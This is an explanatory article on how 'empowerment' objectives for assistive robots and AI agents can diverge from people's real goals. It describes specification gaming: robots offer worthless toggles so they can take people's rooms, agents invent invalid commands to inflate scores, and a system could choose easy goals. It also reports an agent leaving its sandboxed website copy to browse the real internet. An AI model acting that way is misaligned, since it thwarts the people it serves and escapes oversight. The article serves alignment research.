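A human term that covers everyone can still protect the wrong kind of control. Empowerment counts any reliable choice between two outcomes as one bit, whether between two careers or two positions of a switch that nobody needs. A weight, a cap or a floor may therefore keep the human term high while people lose the control they care about. In their November 2026 paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how far empowerment can differ from people's ability to attain their goals.

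### From attaining goals to empowerment

They compare empowerment with individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of goal attainment, and introduce goal revelation to connect the two. Suppose an observer knows which goals a person might have, considers them equally likely and watches what happens. Goal revelation is the number of bits the observer learns about the person's goal. With N possible goals, it is at most log₂ N.

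Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence actually used ≤ empowerment

Each inequality has a short explanation:

1. If no outcome satisfies two goals at once, the observer can guess the goal from the outcome. Someone who ends up in the kitchen probably meant to go there. The more reliably people attain their goals, the more often such guesses are right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this success rate into a minimum number of bits.
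2. A goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the information that passes from actions to events.
3. The person's actual behavior is one pattern of choice, and empowerment is the highest value that any pattern could achieve.

Designers can use the theorem to rule out reliable control but not to confirm it. A person with four possible goals and less than two bits of empowerment can't reliably attain all four, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can attain any of them.

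### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues demonstrate this with a person who stands in a hub with doors to four rooms. Each room is one of the person's four possible goals, and a person who enters a room stays there. The hub also has a board with seven toggles. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip one toggle or wait. The robot enables either the doors or the toggles, but not both.

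If the toggles work, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step (seven flips or waiting). If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one.

| What the robot enables | Distinguishable paths | Human empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 8³ = 512 | 9 | 0 | None |
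| Doors | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 | 2 | All four |

A robot that maximizes human empowerment enables the toggles and locks the person out of every room. Counting only final states doesn't change this choice, because the person can leave the board in 64 patterns (6 bits) but can end up in only five places (2.32 bits). If empowerment counts whole paths, a longer horizon makes the error worse. At 100 steps, the board scores 300 bits and the doors score 8.65.

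The toggles are worthless only because none of the person's goals involves them. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove that empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people do on average, under conditions that include a long horizon and goals spread evenly over all possible states. On the toggle board, a person with such goals would care about every pattern of toggles as much as about the rooms. Most real goals are much coarser. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

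Myers and colleagues also use effective empowerment, a version of the measure that counts only the influence a person's actual behavior produces. Someone who keeps trying locked doors has no such influence, so this version would favor opening the doors. But if the person gives up and flips toggles at random, the board could again score up to 9 bits.

### Paying with worthless bits

The toggle board undermines the exchange rate in E_H + w E_R. Suppose the robot gains 100 bits by filling the four rooms with its own equipment and can then enable the toggles. Human empowerment rises by 5.30 bits, so the sum shows no human loss to weigh against the robot's gain. The robot therefore fills the rooms and enables the toggles at any weight, including zero.

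Fewer than seven toggles can hide the loss. Over three steps, two toggles give the person 4.75 bits, more than the doors give. Over five steps or more, one toggle is enough.

One might reply that a robot able to provide both the toggles and the doors would do so, and that closing the doors would then count as a loss. This is correct, but the toggles make the loss look much smaller. In an extension of the example in which both work until the person enters a room, the figures for three steps are:

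| Toggles available | Recorded loss if the robot closes all four doors (bits) | Robot gain that justifies it at w = 0.01 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | 370 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 6 |

The person loses all four goals in every row. With 100 toggles, the recorded loss is small enough that a rule limiting it to half a bit would let the robot close every door. A floor on human empowerment fails even more easily, because the robot can add toggles until the person is above the floor and then take the rooms.

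### An interface that delivers the wrong goal

Goal revelation has its own weakness, because it can stay high when a person never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person with two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal, and the floor from goal attainment is 0.53 bits. If someone swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets the intended goal and the floor falls to zero.

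Empowerment doesn't change either, since the number of distinguishable outcomes is the same. The example assumes that the person keeps acting as before. Someone who discovered the swap could press the other button, but learning more wouldn't open the locked doors in the toggle-board example.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, illustrate the same problem with a keyboard whose keys have been shuffled. Each key still produces exactly one character, so the keyboard transmits as much information as before, but it is much harder to use. They assume that confused people give noisier commands, and score an interface by the information shared between a person's command and the resulting change of state. In 540,000 examples of people typing, playing video games and controlling simulated robots, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task. In each of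 the five domains, the interface with the highest score was also the most successful. The score is therefore useful for picking the best of several interfaces, but a moderate correlation is weak support for trading its bits at a fixed rate.

### How often the measures agree

The toggle board is an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state had eight actions for the person and five possible outcomes, each of which was a goal. The researchers drew the outcome probabilities at random and assumed the person always chose the action most likely to achieve the goal.

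Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best of the 50 states in 57.8 percent of the environments. Goal revelation and the floor from goal attainment agreed in 41.8 percent. Two unrelated measures would agree only 2 percent of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Disagreements were also usually small. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

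But the researchers caution that their design favors agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so the environments contain no worthless toggles, and no interface has swapped wiring. The correlation between the measures also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation is good evidence that empowerment is a reasonable guide where people care about everything they can influence, but it provides little evidence about environments full of irrelevant settings.

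Experiments with AI agents show that irrelevant control also occurs in practice. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated the effective empowerment of four language models doing tasks on copies of real websites. In three of four kinds of website, models with more empowerment did better at their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Across all the websites, the correlation was only 0.39. One model did poorly on a copy of the forum site Reddit but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40 percent of its attempts it left the copy and browsed the real internet. In a separate customer-service test, smaller models had higher empowerment scores than larger ones because they invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

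These figures describe agents, and the closest evidence about the people they serve comes from simulated players. Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to raise a simulated cook's effective empowerment in the game *Overcooked*. In a cramped kitchen, the pair earned 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random. The kitchen contains little that is irrelevant to cooking, so the assistant had few ways to raise the cook's empowerment without helping with the cooking.

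### Measuring goal attainment

A designer can avoid the toggle-board error by replacing human empowerment with individual power. If the possible goals are the four rooms and staying in the hub, closing the doors lowers individual power from 2.32 bits to zero, however many toggles the robot provides. This replacement doesn't fix the scale mismatch. At w = 0.01, the robot would still close the doors if doing so gained it more than 232 bits of empowerment.

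Since human error lowers individual power, the measure can also favor offering people fewer options. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that chooses how many options, k, to offer a person. The person picks the intended option e^β times as often as any particular other one, where β measures how reliably they choose. The chance of getting the intended option is then

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and individual power is log₂ k + ζ log₂ C, where ζ sets how strongly the measure favors reliable choices. More options raise the first term but lower the second, and the best number is about

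k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

The table applies this to a person who is 20 times as likely to pick the intended option as any one of the others, with ζ = 2.

| Options | Chance of getting the intended one | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 | −1.38 |

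A robot that maximizes empowerment offers as many options as it can. One that maximizes individual power would probably offer about 19.

The best number of menu options is 9 or 10 at ζ = 3 and grows without limit as ζ approaches 1. This result assumes that each added option is one more chance to make a mistake. A search box or a well-organized menu could let people handle many more options.

Heitzig and Potham find a similar advantage when a robot can ask for confirmation before it acts on an order. If the person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and a small discount applies to each delay, asking once raises the discounted chance of the right result from 89 to 96 percent. Asking twice is slightly worse because of the extra delay. A robot that maximizes empowerment ignores such mistakes, so it has no reason to ask.

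### What a goal-based measure requires

Individual power requires a list of possible goals, and the list can bring back the original problem. Heitzig and Potham warn that the list may contain many variants of one goal and few of another, which gives the first more influence. To avoid choosing a list, they suggest making every possible state a goal. On the toggle board, this would count 64 toggle patterns against five places, so the robot would lock the doors again.

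A list that is too short is also dangerous, because the robot has no reason to protect a goal that isn't on it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested a related problem with an assistant that tried to infer where a simulated person wanted to go. Four blocks surrounded the person, and the assistant could move them. When the assistant had two candidate goals, including the right one, the person always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. When the right goal was missing, the person succeeded only 55 percent of the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on it. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment needed no list and always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps. Individual power should be less fragile than goal inference because it doesn't require the robot to guess a single goal, but it also depends on the list.

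The robot also needs a model of how people behave. If it assumed that the person in the menu example was 200 times as likely to choose correctly, when the true figure was 20, it would offer 199 options and calculate an individual power of 5.65 bits. The person would actually have 0.74 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models like this, which they call "wishful thinking".

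Even with a good list and an accurate model, counting possible goals can conflict with the goal a person actually has. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer vacation options after deciding to have a child. An assistant should not discourage the family for that reason, but the decision could lower their individual power just as it lowers their empowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could give more weight to goals it believes a person holds, but it would then have to infer those goals after all.

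Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose checking systems already in use with records of what people tried to do and what happened. The check compares how often people attain their goals with how often they would do so by chance. If people with four possible goals succeed 90 percent of the time and never attain a different goal by accident, the check gives a lower bound of 1.50 bits of goal revelation, out of a possible two. An operator would also have to confirm that people succeed more often than chance, because a system that reliably thwarted them could also score above zero. The researchers advise against training a system on this score, since that would corrupt the measurement.

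They do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself. A robot that maximizes goal attainment may be able to influence which goals are on its list, and could then raise its score by choosing easy ones.
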